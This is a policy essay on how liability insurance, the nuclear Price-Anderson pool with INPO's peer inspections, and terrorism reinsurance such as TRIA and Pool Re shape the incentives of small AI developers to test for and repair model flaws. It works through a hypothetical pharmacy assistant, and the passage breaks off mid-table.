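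An insurer might even pay for the test. The Institute for Law & AI notes in a blog post that once insurers have sold a policy, they benefit directly from anything that makes a claim less likely, which is why car insurers offer safety training. An insurer that had sold this developer $100 million of cover could pay an average of $1.4 million for the test and any repair, and avoid $3.0 million in claims. On a $25 million policy it would avoid only $0.75 million, so it would lose money by paying. An insurer that can drop the developer at the end of the year could also avoid the claims more cheaply by doing that.

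The pharmacy company is in a harder position because it has $4 million and the repair costs $5 million. Suppose it must carry $30 million of cover, and that before any test there is a 10% chance that the dosing fault exists. If the company doesn't test, it pays $0.9 million. If it tests and finds the fault, the fair price of insuring the unrepaired assistant rises to 90% of $30 million, or $27 million. The company can afford neither the insurance nor the repair, so it has to close.

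The company's average loss from testing is only $0.4 million, a tenth of what it owns, so on average it should test. But testing would replace a bill its founders can pay with a one-in-ten chance of losing the company, and they may prefer the bill. Discovery cover for the $5 million repair would cost about $0.5 million. The company could then test, pay almost nothing to insure against this fault, and be $0.4 million better off than if it had not tested.

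### What happens to a policy after bad news

The insurers in these examples know what each test costs and set prices to match. In practice, a developer that finds a flaw has to deal with a policy that probably doesn't mention testing.

The difficulty can begin with the application form, which commonly asks whether anyone at the company knows of facts that could lead to a claim. Suppose the pharmacy company runs its simulated conversations in November, finds the dosing fault, and then applies for a policy that starts in January. If it answers honestly, the insurer will probably refuse to cover it or exclude injuries caused by wrong doses. If it lies and the patients later sue, the insurer may be able to void the policy from its start date. If the company had never run the conversations, it could have answered that it knew of no such facts, though its engineers' suspicions might make even that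 answer risky.

Many policies also exclude problems that the company knew about before a certain date, whether or not the form asked about them. These terms exist because companies could otherwise look for faults first and buy insurance only when they found one.

Now suppose the company buys the policy in January and finds a fault when it tests in March. Whether the insurer pays depends on which event must fall within the policy year. An occurrence policy, the usual kind for general liability, covers injuries that happen during the year, even if the victims sue much later. It would cover patients hurt in February. But such policies generally exclude injuries that the company expected, so the company would risk losing its cover if it left the fault in place after March.

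Insurers usually sell professional and technology cover as claims-made policies, which pay for claims that victims bring during the policy year. If the patients hurt in February don't sue until the following year, the first policy will have expired and won't pay. By then the company has had to renew and disclose the fault on the renewal form, so the new policy may exclude the patients' claims. The company would then have no cover for those claims, even though it had bought insurance every year.

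Many claims-made policies offer a way around this, called notice of circumstances. The company tells its insurer about the problem during the policy year, and the insurer treats any later claim arising from the problem as if the victim had made it that year. But insurers usually want details, such as what went wrong and who may have been hurt. Alarming simulated conversations, with no known victim, may not be specific enough. The notice also creates another document about the fault, which the patients' lawyers may try to obtain.

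Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that insurance leaves some incentive to be careful, because annual renewal lets insurers charge more after a bad record of claims. But an insurer could also charge more after a bad test, which could discourage testing. Even if the company found and repaired the flaw, the insurer might see that as evidence of good management or as a sign that the product has other flaws.

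A company usually needs cover before it tests. Insurers can spread the cost of a 3% chance of a claim over many customers, but if a test shows that they should expect to pay nine times out of ten, the premium would have to be nearly as large as the claim. A company that tests while it has a policy at least has an insurer that agreed to the risk before anyone knew the result. To make the company comfortable about testing, the insurer would have to promise that, for several years, it would not use what it learned to raise the price or withdraw the cover.

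Even then, insurance may not pay for the repair. Standard general liability policies exclude the cost of recalling or fixing the insured company's own product. But some policies for building contractors pay to correct a design error before it leads to a claim, and insurance for underground fuel tanks can pay to clean up a leak that the owner finds.

### AI exclusions in 2026

Many American insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. More than 60 filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the policy would not pay even if a plaintiff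 only alleged that AI was used.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has made it easy for them to exclude generative AI by releasing optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) from a general liability policy. Another removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers products. Either of these would leave the pharmacy company with no cover for its injured patients under that policy. The third removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

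An insurer that files an exclusion gets permission to use it but may never do so. AIG told regulators about the growing risk of claims from generative AI but has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed thinks most filings will lead to adoption. Rosanes reports, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, that an insurance marketplace counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to the end of July, with 2,369 already in force. These counts don't show how many insurers are involved, since one insurer can file several forms in dozens of states.

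In September 2026, the research institute RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a study in which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined the filings. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but that RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the AI exclusions. Romanosky and Robinson found that some insurers exclude AI and others expressly cover some of its risks, and they infer that the largest group does neither.

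Insurers call this third position silent cover. A company with a silent policy may well be able to claim for an AI accident, but Hinton reports RAND's warning that silence makes a dispute more likely. Trout and colleagues believe that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, and that insurers have not charged for it. A policy that doesn't mention AI almost certainly costs the same whether or not the customer tests its models. So silent cover, like the flat-price policy in the example, may protect victims but gives a small developer no reason to look for flaws.

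Exclusions would push small developers back toward having no insurance, which leaves them little to lose by not knowing about serious flaws in their systems. They may find the change hard to notice. The law firm Fenwick warns that cover can shrink through revised definitions and base forms, without any conspicuous exclusion of AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

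### What a small developer can buy

Several firms sell insurance specifically for AI. Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of Lloyd's of London insurers, offers up to $25 million of cover per customer for failures such as false or inaccurate outputs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup in San Francisco, offers up to $50 million. CSIS gives these amounts as the top of the range for specialist policies. In the example, $25 million was not quite enough to make testing financially worthwhile, but $50 million was. A company of thirty people may get much less than either maximum.

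Other products fit small developers less well. Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026, is for medium and large companies that use generative AI. AXA XL covers companies that develop their own models, but only for poisoned training data, breaches of rights in that data, and violations of the EU's AI Act. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June. A developer would have to check whether such a product covers physical injury. Technology policies often leave that to general liability insurance, and the new exclusions can remove it there.

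RAND found no standalone AI policy in the admitted market, where state regulators review the policy forms. Specialist policies exist outside that market, but to buy one, a small developer has to find a specialist seller and read an unfamiliar contract that no regulator has reviewed.

A small developer that adapts another firm's model can't expect much help with liability from that firm. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI and its main competitors promise to cover customers against some copyright claims, but CSIS notes that the promise doesn't cover deaths or injuries.

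Specialist insurers sometimes look at how an AI system performs. Under Munich Re's aiSure policy, the insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and Munich Re pays if the system misses it. Munich Re has also evaluated a mortgage-screening tool that it covers. Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI. This costs both sides less than an evaluation, but the insurer has to rely on the customer's answers.

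AIUC combines insurance with certification. Its AIUC-1 standard for AI agents calls for outside testing for harmful outputs, false statements and resistance to attack. This comes closest to a policy that rewards testing, because a developer has to submit to tests to get the certificate. AIUC has a reason to make the tests demanding, since it arranges insurance for the same agents, although it also earns money from certifying them. But a general battery of tests could still miss a fault that affects only people with failing kidneys, because somebody who understands the product has to think of testing for it.

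Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works at AIUC, want insurers to go further and use test scores to set prices. They argue that AI changes too quickly for insurers to rely on past claims, so a test of the current system is better evidence of its risk. Premiums would then depend on testing, as they did in the favorable version of the example. However, a developer that thought a bad score would raise its premium would have a reason to avoid any test its insurer did not require.

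Past claims would be a poor guide for another reason. In the database of lawsuits that RAND examined, 150 of the 249 cases about generative AI concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. An insurer could not learn from those 150 cases how much a test for dangerous medical advice reduces the chance of a claim.

### Whether the gap will last

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used insurers' public materials to compare 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They identified many companies' dependence on a few base models as the new obstacle to insuring AI. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. They advise insurers to exclude losses from a failure at one of these providers, because such losses would be correlated.

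This is sensible for an insurer, but it could exclude the most important risk for a small developer that adapts somebody else's model. If the pharmacy assistant gave dangerous advice, the insurer could argue that the fault was already in the base model. The company would then have to show the insurer that its own training had caused the fault, which would be awkward if it was also denying carelessness in court.

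In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey suggest that such problems are temporary and predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that policies that don't mention AI already cover much AI liability, and that insurers have begun to sell small amounts of explicit cover. Insurance against cyberattacks started in the same way, and American companies now spend $16.6 billion a year on it.

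Those who expect a lasting gap point to the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million in 2025, though Semafor's sources disputed the figure. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and that its insurance did not pay the full amount. The company warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) describes AI companies that cannot buy enough insurance and are thinking of setting aside their own money instead.

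This evidence matters less for a small developer. Insurers can afford to pay a single judgment of $30 million or even $100 million, as they do in other industries. They cannot easily afford the same judgment against hundreds of developers that have adapted the same model. In this respect, AI differs less from cyber risk than CSIS argues. CSIS bases the contrast on the claim that a break-in at one company does not automatically spread to every company with the same software. But in 2024, as CSIS mentions, a failure at the security company CrowdStrike disrupted many businesses at once, and the market for cyber insurance survived.

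A better argument for a lasting gap is that insurers cannot properly assess the risks they are covering. The Geneva Association, an insurer-funded research body, judged in 2025 that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether a risk is insurable. One of them is whether the insurer knows roughly as much about the risk as the customer does. Cyber insurance also took about 20 years to mature, and a similar wait would be too long for small developers, who are selling their products now.

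Cyber insurance also gives a reason to doubt that more cover would lead to more testing. In a 2025 study, which CSIS summarizes, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers had competed on price and on how much they covered, and had done little to make their customers more secure. The insurers' checks on customers were shallow and inconsistently enforced. If AI insurance follows the same course, companies will be able to buy it, as Abraham and Sharkey say, but a small developer will pay the same premium whether or not it tests.

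## Nuclear power: reactor owners pay for one another's accidents

In the 1950s, American insurers knew even less about nuclear reactors than they know about AI today. They usually covered risks such as car accidents, which happen often enough for past claims to predict future ones and cost little enough for one company to pay. Reactors had no record of claims, and there would be few of them across which to spread the cost of a loss. A single accident could ruin an insurer that had covered it alone.

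In 1956 a group of insurance companies formed a pool to share the risk at every reactor. Together they offered $60 million of liability cover, when no other American industry had ever had access to more than $15 million. Electric utilities were still wary of building reactors, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a report to Congress by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Real utilities were thus more cautious than the judgment-proof one in Shavell's example, perhaps because they already had profitable businesses to lose.

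Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to reassure the nuclear industry and ensure that accident victims would get some money. The law limited total liability for an accident to $560 million, with insurers paying the first $60 million and the federal government the other $500 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with contributions from reactor owners. Every new reactor added a contributor. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, insurance and owners' contributions together exceeded $560 million, which in effect ended the federal promise to pay for accidents at large reactors.

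### Who pays after an accident today

The current rules for large reactors apply to any that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, which includes every commercial reactor now running in the United States. The owner must first buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium in 2025 was about $1.1 million for a single-reactor site.

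The second layer consists of retrospective assessments, which pool members owe only after one of them has suffered a loss. The owners divide any damages above $500 million equally among all the reactors in the pool, up to $158 million per reactor. In July 2025 the pool had 95 reactors, including a closed one in California, so this layer could raise about $15 billion. If a court finds that this may not be enough, the owners owe up to 5% more per reactor. With that extra 5%, the two layers total about $16.3 billion.

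The industry owes nothing beyond that amount. Congress has committed to consider further help for victims, but the law does not specify where the money would come from (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025). New reactors can join on these terms until 31 December 2065, and those that join keep their protection for as long as they operate.

Suppose an accident does $4.3 billion of damage to the public. The insurers pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners pay the remaining $3.8 billion, which comes to $40 million for each of the 95 reactors. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so owners pay $24.7 million per reactor in the first year and $15.3 million in the second. A company with ten reactors pays $400 million over the two years. Because the payouts exceed 15% of the available funds, a federal court has to approve a plan that decides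 which claims come first.

The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same $40 million as everyone else, or about 1% of the damages above the first layer. By itself, this would be an extreme case of moral hazard. But the owner also loses its reactor and has to clean up the site.

Victims of a severe release have an easier time in court than the pharmacy company's patients would. The reactor's owner must waive most of its legal defenses, so victims need to prove only that the release caused their injuries. They also don't have to work out which company was at fault, because the owner's policy covers any supplier or contractor that contributed to the accident. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States all exclude nuclear accidents, much as many insurers now want to exclude AI. The nuclear exclusion does less harm because the owner must buy a separate policy that covers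 the same losses.

No accident has cost enough to draw on the second layer. The closest was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, about half of the $140 million of insurance available at the time.

We therefore don't know how reliably owners would pay a large assessment. If some defaulted, the insurers would advance up to $30 million for one accident, only slightly more than a single reactor can owe in one year, and recover it later with interest. Default became a more pressing concern when limited liability companies began to own reactors, since a parent company can keep most of its wealth out of a subsidiary's reach. Congress's auditors, the GAO, reviewed the insurance rules for such owners in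 *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

### Smaller duties for smaller reactors

An assessment of $158 million could bankrupt the owner of a small reactor. One concession is that small modular reactors installed together at one site count as a single reactor if each can generate 100 to 300 megawatts and the whole plant no more than 1,300. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts owe no assessments. They buy a liability policy of $4.5 million to $74 million, depending on the reactor's capacity and how many people live nearby, and the federal government pays for further damage until the total reaches $560 million. Reactors that produce less than 10 megawatts of heat need only $1 million to $2.5 million of cover, according to the American Nuclear Society.

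| Plant | Liability insurance required | Most it can owe for another plant's accident |
|---|---|---|
| One large reactor | $500 million | $165.9 million |
| Six 120-megawatt reactors | $500 million | $165.9 million |
| Six 77-megawatt reactors | At most $74 million | Nothing |

The plant in the last row, designed by NuScale, has nearly two-thirds of the capacity of the plant above it, but its owner would have much smaller obligations because each reactor falls below the threshold. Taxpayers would make up the difference, up to $486 million after an accident. Exempting small members from a pool's assessments leaves a shortfall that somebody has to cover, and a sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it.

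The NRC has considered requiring more cover for these reactors. In April 2026 it proposed a faster way to license microreactors, the smallest kind (NRC, 2026). The Health Physics Society, a radiation-safety association, lists the insurance regulations among those the proposal affects (HPS, 2026).

### Two insurers and an inspectorate

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is the present form of the pool that began in 1956. It sells the $500 million liability policies and would collect the assessments after an accident. In 2019 it had 23 member companies. Each member receives a fixed share of the premiums and pays a fixed share of the losses, but does not have to pay any other member's share.

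Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, owned by the utilities, that covers damage to their own plants. The Three Mile Island accident showed why they needed one. Cleaning up the reactor took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times as much as the liability claims. The NRC now requires $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for stabilizing and decontaminating a damaged reactor, and only NEIL sells it. The credit rating agency AM Best reports that NEIL aims to have enough money to pay for two losses at the full policy limit.

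The two insurers also share each other's risks. NEIL took on 27.1% of ANI's liability risk in 2019, and members of ANI's pool reinsure some of NEIL's property cover, according to ANI's *Insurance* page. So the reactor owners bear part of the first layer through NEIL, their mutual, as well as all of the second.

Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island, to inspect one another's plants. It does not insure anyone. The utilities fund INPO, and their chief executives fill most of its board seats. Every company that runs an American nuclear plant has been a member from the start.

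According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a team of 15 to 20 people inspects each plant about every two years against standards that often go beyond what the law requires. The team watches the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies and looks at maintenance, training, and whether managers put safety first. Some team members work for other utilities. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for inspections and other short assignments.

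### What happens to a plant with a fault

A bad record can raise a plant's liability premium, but not by much. ANI bases the premium mainly on the reactor's size and location. It then compares the reactor's history of radioactive releases, regulatory problems and abnormal events with that of the other reactors it insures, and raises or lowers the premium accordingly. Even if a reported fault added 20% to the average premium for a single reactor, the owner would pay only $220,000 more a year, which is very little for an electric utility.

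ANI puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve fund and returns part of it to owners ten years later, depending on claims against the whole industry. In 2018 it returned $53 million, or about 92% of what owners had paid into the reserve in 2008. A utility therefore gains a little when other utilities are careful, but its own care has only a small effect on its refund. The assessments do not reward care, since owners owe the same amount for every large reactor, whatever its record.

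NEIL can also read INPO's inspection reports. Utilities that belong to both organizations let it review them at INPO's office for anything that could affect whether it can insure a plant. INPO's account of this arrangement does not mention premiums, so it is evidence that a very bad inspection could threaten a plant's cover, but not that a slightly better one lowers its premium.

Each inspection ends with a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). INPO gives the grade privately to the utility's chief executive, but executives at other companies can learn about the plant in other ways. Some of their employees may have served on the inspection team, and all plants now report the same performance data, which members can use to compare themselves with the rest of the industry, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an interview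 with an INPO executive.

A plant that admits to a fault mostly gets help. Place told Gallier that INPO documents the problem and its causes and works with the plant to correct it. INPO also reports on events at one plant so that others can avoid similar ones. If a utility refuses to act, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which would make insurance harder to get. As of 2007, INPO had never had to do this.

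Members agree to keep the inspection reports confidential and to avoid bringing INPO's documents into lawsuits. This removes some of the legal risk that Ramakrishnan sees in a company's safety records, although a court might still order a utility to produce the documents. Even with this confidentiality, INPO has to make sure that somebody reports a fault to the NRC if federal rules require it and the utility has not done so.

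ANI's policies also stay in force until someone cancels them or claims use up the limit. Unlike the pharmacy company with ordinary insurance, a reactor owner that finds a fault in March does not have to buy a new policy the following January from an insurer that now knows about the fault.

However, each utility pays for its own repairs. INPO supplies experts, and the insurance that the NRC requires pays only after an accident. This is enough for most utilities, which can afford to fix their plants. The pharmacy company has only $4 million, so it could not afford a $5 million repair even with good advice.

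### The size of the subsidy

Critics of Price-Anderson argue that the liability limit is a subsidy, because reactor owners wouldn't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. Supporters reply that it has cost taxpayers almost nothing. Both can be right, since a promise to bear a rare loss has value even in years when the loss does not happen.

One way to estimate that value is to multiply the damage above the limit by its probability. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of an accident that damages a reactor's core at 5% over ten years. If that figure covers the whole American fleet, the chance is about 0.5% a year. Most of these accidents, like Three Mile Island, would do far less harm than Fukushima. If one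 in ten did $90 billion of damage, the expected damage above the $16.3 billion limit would be about $37 million a year, or $0.4 million for each of the 95 reactors.

That estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If every core accident did $90 billion of damage, the subsidy would be $3.9 million per reactor. Arceneaux and colleagues give a higher figure for Fukushima, more than $200 billion, though this may include losses other than damage to the public. With $200 billion in place of $90 billion, the first estimate rises to $1 million per reactor and the second to $9.7 million.

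Another method is to estimate the price of insurance for the missing $74 billion. Owners of single reactors pay about $1.1 million a year for their first $500 million of cover, or $2,200 for each $1 million. Higher layers should be cheaper because losses rarely reach them. The missing cover would cost about $16 million a year per reactor at a tenth of that rate, or $1.6 million at a hundredth. No insurer sells $74 billion of cover, so nobody can check which discount is right.

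Both methods probably overstate how much the liability limit saves owners. If Congress abolished the limit, a utility worth $10 billion could still lose no more than $10 billion, and its victims would bear the rest of the damage. Part of what critics call a nuclear subsidy is therefore an advantage shared by any company that can't pay for all the harm it causes. The calculations also leave out the federal government's promise to pay for accidents at small reactors, where the limit is still $560 million.

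### Whether the pool made reactors safer

American nuclear plants have improved a great deal since the early 1980s. INPO reports that a typical plant then produced only 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses to workers and industrial accident rates had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

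The NRC's data point the same way. The agency looks for events that made damage to a reactor's core more likely and sorts them into eight groups. Over the ten years to 2020, events in six of the groups became less common, and the frequency of those in the other two did not change. In its reviews for 2025, the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

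Sharing liability alone cannot have produced this improvement. Insurers had pooled the risk since 1956, and Congress provided for retrospective assessments in 1975. Both arrangements were in place when the accident at Three Mile Island happened, and plants were still performing poorly in the early 1980s.

The assessments also give owners only a modest financial reason to watch one another. If the chance of an accident that damages a core is 0.5% a year, and every such accident leads to the full $158 million assessment, an owner can expect to pay about $0.8 million a year per reactor. If only one in ten does, the expected cost falls to $79,000. Three Mile Island led to no assessments, yet the utilities founded INPO the same year. Their stated reason was that one utility's actions affect all the others. Place made a similar argument to Gallier, saying that a serious event at any plant creates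 difficulties for the whole industry. The utilities probably had more to fear from public opposition and new restrictions than from the assessments.

INPO's inspections began just before the improvement, so they are a more plausible cause than the assessments. But the government regulator, the NRC, was licensing and inspecting the same plants throughout, and it made further safety demands after major accidents. It still spends thousands of hours a year inspecting each reactor. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a change in how the NRC sets its priorities. Utilities also had a commercial motive, because a plant earns nothing while it is shut down. Since every operator belongs to INPO, nobody can compare members with similar plants outside it.

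Particular inspection programs have a mixed record. Around 2003, problems with electrical generators were causing about five unplanned shutdowns a year across the industry, up from two. INPO started special visits in 2004, and by 2007 it could report only that the trend had stabilized and might be starting to improve. In 2002 the industry learned that the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had badly deteriorated, despite regular visits by both INPO and the NRC. INPO blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, and its inspections began to cover how every other plant had responded to the incident.

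Peer inspection probably helped make nuclear plants safer, but there is no evidence from the industry of how well it works without a regulator. The evidence that shared liability made plants safer is weaker than the evidence for peer inspection.

### Why small AI developers are a harder case

Price-Anderson can charge the same amount for every large reactor because the owners can all be expected to pay it. AI developers range from Google to companies of thirty people. If every developer were charged the same amount, a sum that Google would barely notice could bankrupt the pharmacy company, and a sum small enough for the pharmacy company to afford would raise little money. If the pool charged members according to their assets, the largest developers would pay most of the cost of flaws in other companies' products, so they would have little reason to join voluntarily.

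Small developers can also start up and shut down easily. The number of American reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020, slowly enough for the NRC to see how much money the second layer would lose. A small AI company can close within weeks of hearing that an assessment is likely, and its founders can start another. New companies are a problem even for INPO. Place told Gallier that INPO has had little communication with some new reactor companies, many of which are developing microreactors.

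AI developers' losses are also more likely to be correlated than reactor owners' losses. If a reactor fails, most of the others can normally keep running and earn the money to pay for the accident. But developers that share a flawed base model would owe assessments while facing lawsuits of their own.

Above all, reactor owners need a license, which they cannot keep without liability insurance. Losing INPO membership would put that insurance at risk, so owners have a strong reason to cooperate with inspectors and fix the problems they find. A pool of AI developers could expel a member that refused to test its model or repair a flaw, but in most places the company could keep selling the model.

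## Terrorism reinsurance: the government pays above the insurers' share

A government can also support ordinary insurers without organizing the firms they insure into a pool. Britain and the United States both did this for terrorism after insurers withdrew. A large attack, like a flaw in a widely used AI model, is rare and hard to predict, and it can produce many claims at once.

### Two withdrawals

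In April 1992 the Provisional IRA exploded a large bomb outside the Baltic Exchange in London's financial district. Later that year, reinsurers announced that they would stop covering terrorist damage to commercial buildings in Britain. Insurers did not want to carry the risk alone, so they prepared to exclude it from policies renewed in 1993. This was a serious problem for building owners, because lenders and leases commonly require insurance. The government promised to back Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer that insurers set up in 1993. In April of that year, a second bomb devastated Bishopsgate, a nearby street.

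American insurers normally covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge until September 2001. The attacks that month cost insurers and reinsurers about $60 billion in today's money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Reinsurers bore about two-thirds of this, and both groups then began to exclude terrorism.

According to the House Committee on Financial Services' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), insurers had too little data to price the risk. Some raised their prices steeply, and others refused to cover terrorism at all. This caused the most trouble for new construction projects and for employers with many workers in one place, in cities such as New York and San Francisco. Congress warned that the lack of cover "could seriously hamper" construction and property purchases.

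### Who pays under the American program

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 created a program that was supposed to last three years. Every insurer that sells the relevant kinds of commercial policy must take part and offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as its cover for other losses. The Act does not limit the price, and most customers may decline the cover. Workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, is the exception because state law requires it to cover terrorism. Insurers pay the government nothing in advance for its share of the risk.

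The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. The attack must be violent or dangerous, do damage in the United States (with a few exceptions abroad), and aim to coerce the public or the government. It must also cause more than $5 million in losses. Nobody can challenge the secretary's decision in court.

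The cause of a loss therefore matters as much as its size. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, which helps run the program, modeled a ransomware worm that spreads through a flaw in an operating system. Its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) estimates that such worms would cost 61 insurers $49.2 billion in a one-in-1,000 year, almost 12 times their annual premiums for cyber insurance. The government could share the loss if terrorists released the worm, but not if ordinary criminals did. Losses from an accidental flaw in an AI model would not qualify either, however large they were.

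The government pays only if insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in the year. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before on the relevant kinds of policy. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that deductible.

Suppose an attack in 2026 costs two insurers $1.5 billion:

| | Smaller insurer | Larger insurer | Total |
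|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant premiums in 2025 | $1 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| Deductible | $200 million | $1 billion | |
| Insured losses | $700 million | $800 million | $1.5 billion |
| Government pays | $400 million | Nothing | $400 million |
| Insurer pays | $300 million | $800 million | $1.1 billion |

The larger insurer gets nothing, although it lost more, because its loss is below its deductible.

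The government then has to recover its $400 million. Under the Act, the amount it must collect depends on how far insurers' own payments fall short of a benchmark, which is $58.7 billion for 2026 or the total insured loss, whichever is lower. Here the benchmark is $1.5 billion and insurers paid $1.1 billion. The Treasury must collect 140% of the $400 million shortfall, or $560 million, through a surcharge on all relevant commercial policies in the country, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. Premiums on these policies came to $327 billion in 2025, so a surcharge of about 0.17% for one year would be enough.

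The smaller insurer's customers would pay about $1.7 million of that surcharge, although their insurer received $400 million. The nuclear pool's assessments have the same weakness, because the owner of the failed reactor pays no more than anyone else.

Taxpayers can lose money only on much larger attacks. If an attack cost $100 billion and insurers bore half of it, they would pay $8.7 billion less than the benchmark, and the Treasury would have to collect 140% of that difference, or $12.2 billion. It could choose to recover the rest of its $50 billion through a further surcharge of up to 3% a year, which would raise about $9.8 billion a year. Once insured losses in a year reach $100 billion, the government and insurers that have met their deductibles pay nothing toward losses above that amount, so the insured businesses bear the rest.

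The formula favors insurers that collect little in premiums. In 2026 the Federal Insurance Office asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical physical and cyber attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia. They estimated losses of $14.6 billion, of which the government would pay $4.8 billion. It would pay 26% of the losses of the larger American insurers but 48% of the losses of captives, insurers that companies set up to insure themselves. Captives collect relatively little in premiums, so their deductibles are very small. If a program for AI copied this formula, a developer could insure itself through a captive and shift much of its risk to the government.

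### Renewal beyond 2027

Congress has extended the program four times, and the current law expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373–15 to extend it for another seven years (IA Magazine, *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*). The House bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million, starting in 2029. On 28 September the Senate unanimously passed its own extension to 2034, but the chambers still had to agree on one text (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Newsroom America listed a House vote for 8 December on a bill with the same title as the Senate's.

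Neither chamber has shown much interest in charging insurers in advance. In January the House committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have required a study of an annual fee. It would also have cut the government's share to 70% and shortened the extension to five years, so members may have had other reasons to oppose it.

### Britain collects premiums before the loss

Pool Re's members are insurers that sell cover for commercial property in Britain. They pay premiums into Pool Re's fund every year. After an attack, each member pays losses up to a fixed amount, and the fund pays the rest. If the fund runs out, the British Treasury lends Pool Re whatever it needs, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums. Pool Re also pays the Treasury for this promise.

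For most of its history, Pool Re required members to pass on all their terrorism cover, so they could not insure the safe buildings themselves and pass on only the dangerous ones. This dealt with adverse selection among members. Pool Re also charged more for buildings in central London than in rural areas.

Pool Re uses part of its income to buy protection from private investors and reinsurers. In 2019 it issued the first catastrophe bond for terrorism, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a large enough attack occurs. Its private protection now totals £2.85 billion, including £100 million from such bonds, according to the Federal Insurance Office. Private firms therefore price part of the risk, and they would lose money before the British Treasury had to lend any.

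Charging in advance has two advantages over a surcharge after the loss. The price can reflect each customer's risk while the customer can still reduce it, and a company that closes after an attack has already paid its share. The second advantage would matter a great deal for AI, because a small developer can shut down before anyone bills it. After a terrorist attack, American insurers can at least add the surcharge to the policies of the many businesses that survive.

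An advance charge encourages care only if taking care lowers the charge. A premium based on location gives the owner of a London office no reason to install stronger windows. Pool Re later introduced a modest discount for businesses that assessed their own security, which is closer to paying an AI developer to test for flaws.

### Cover returned, with few attacks to test it

In 2003, the American program's first full year, 27% of commercial policies included terrorism cover. By 2006 the figure was about 60%, and in 2025 it was 76%. These figures leave out workers' compensation. Other measures look less healthy:

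| Share that includes terrorism cover | 2018 | 2025 |
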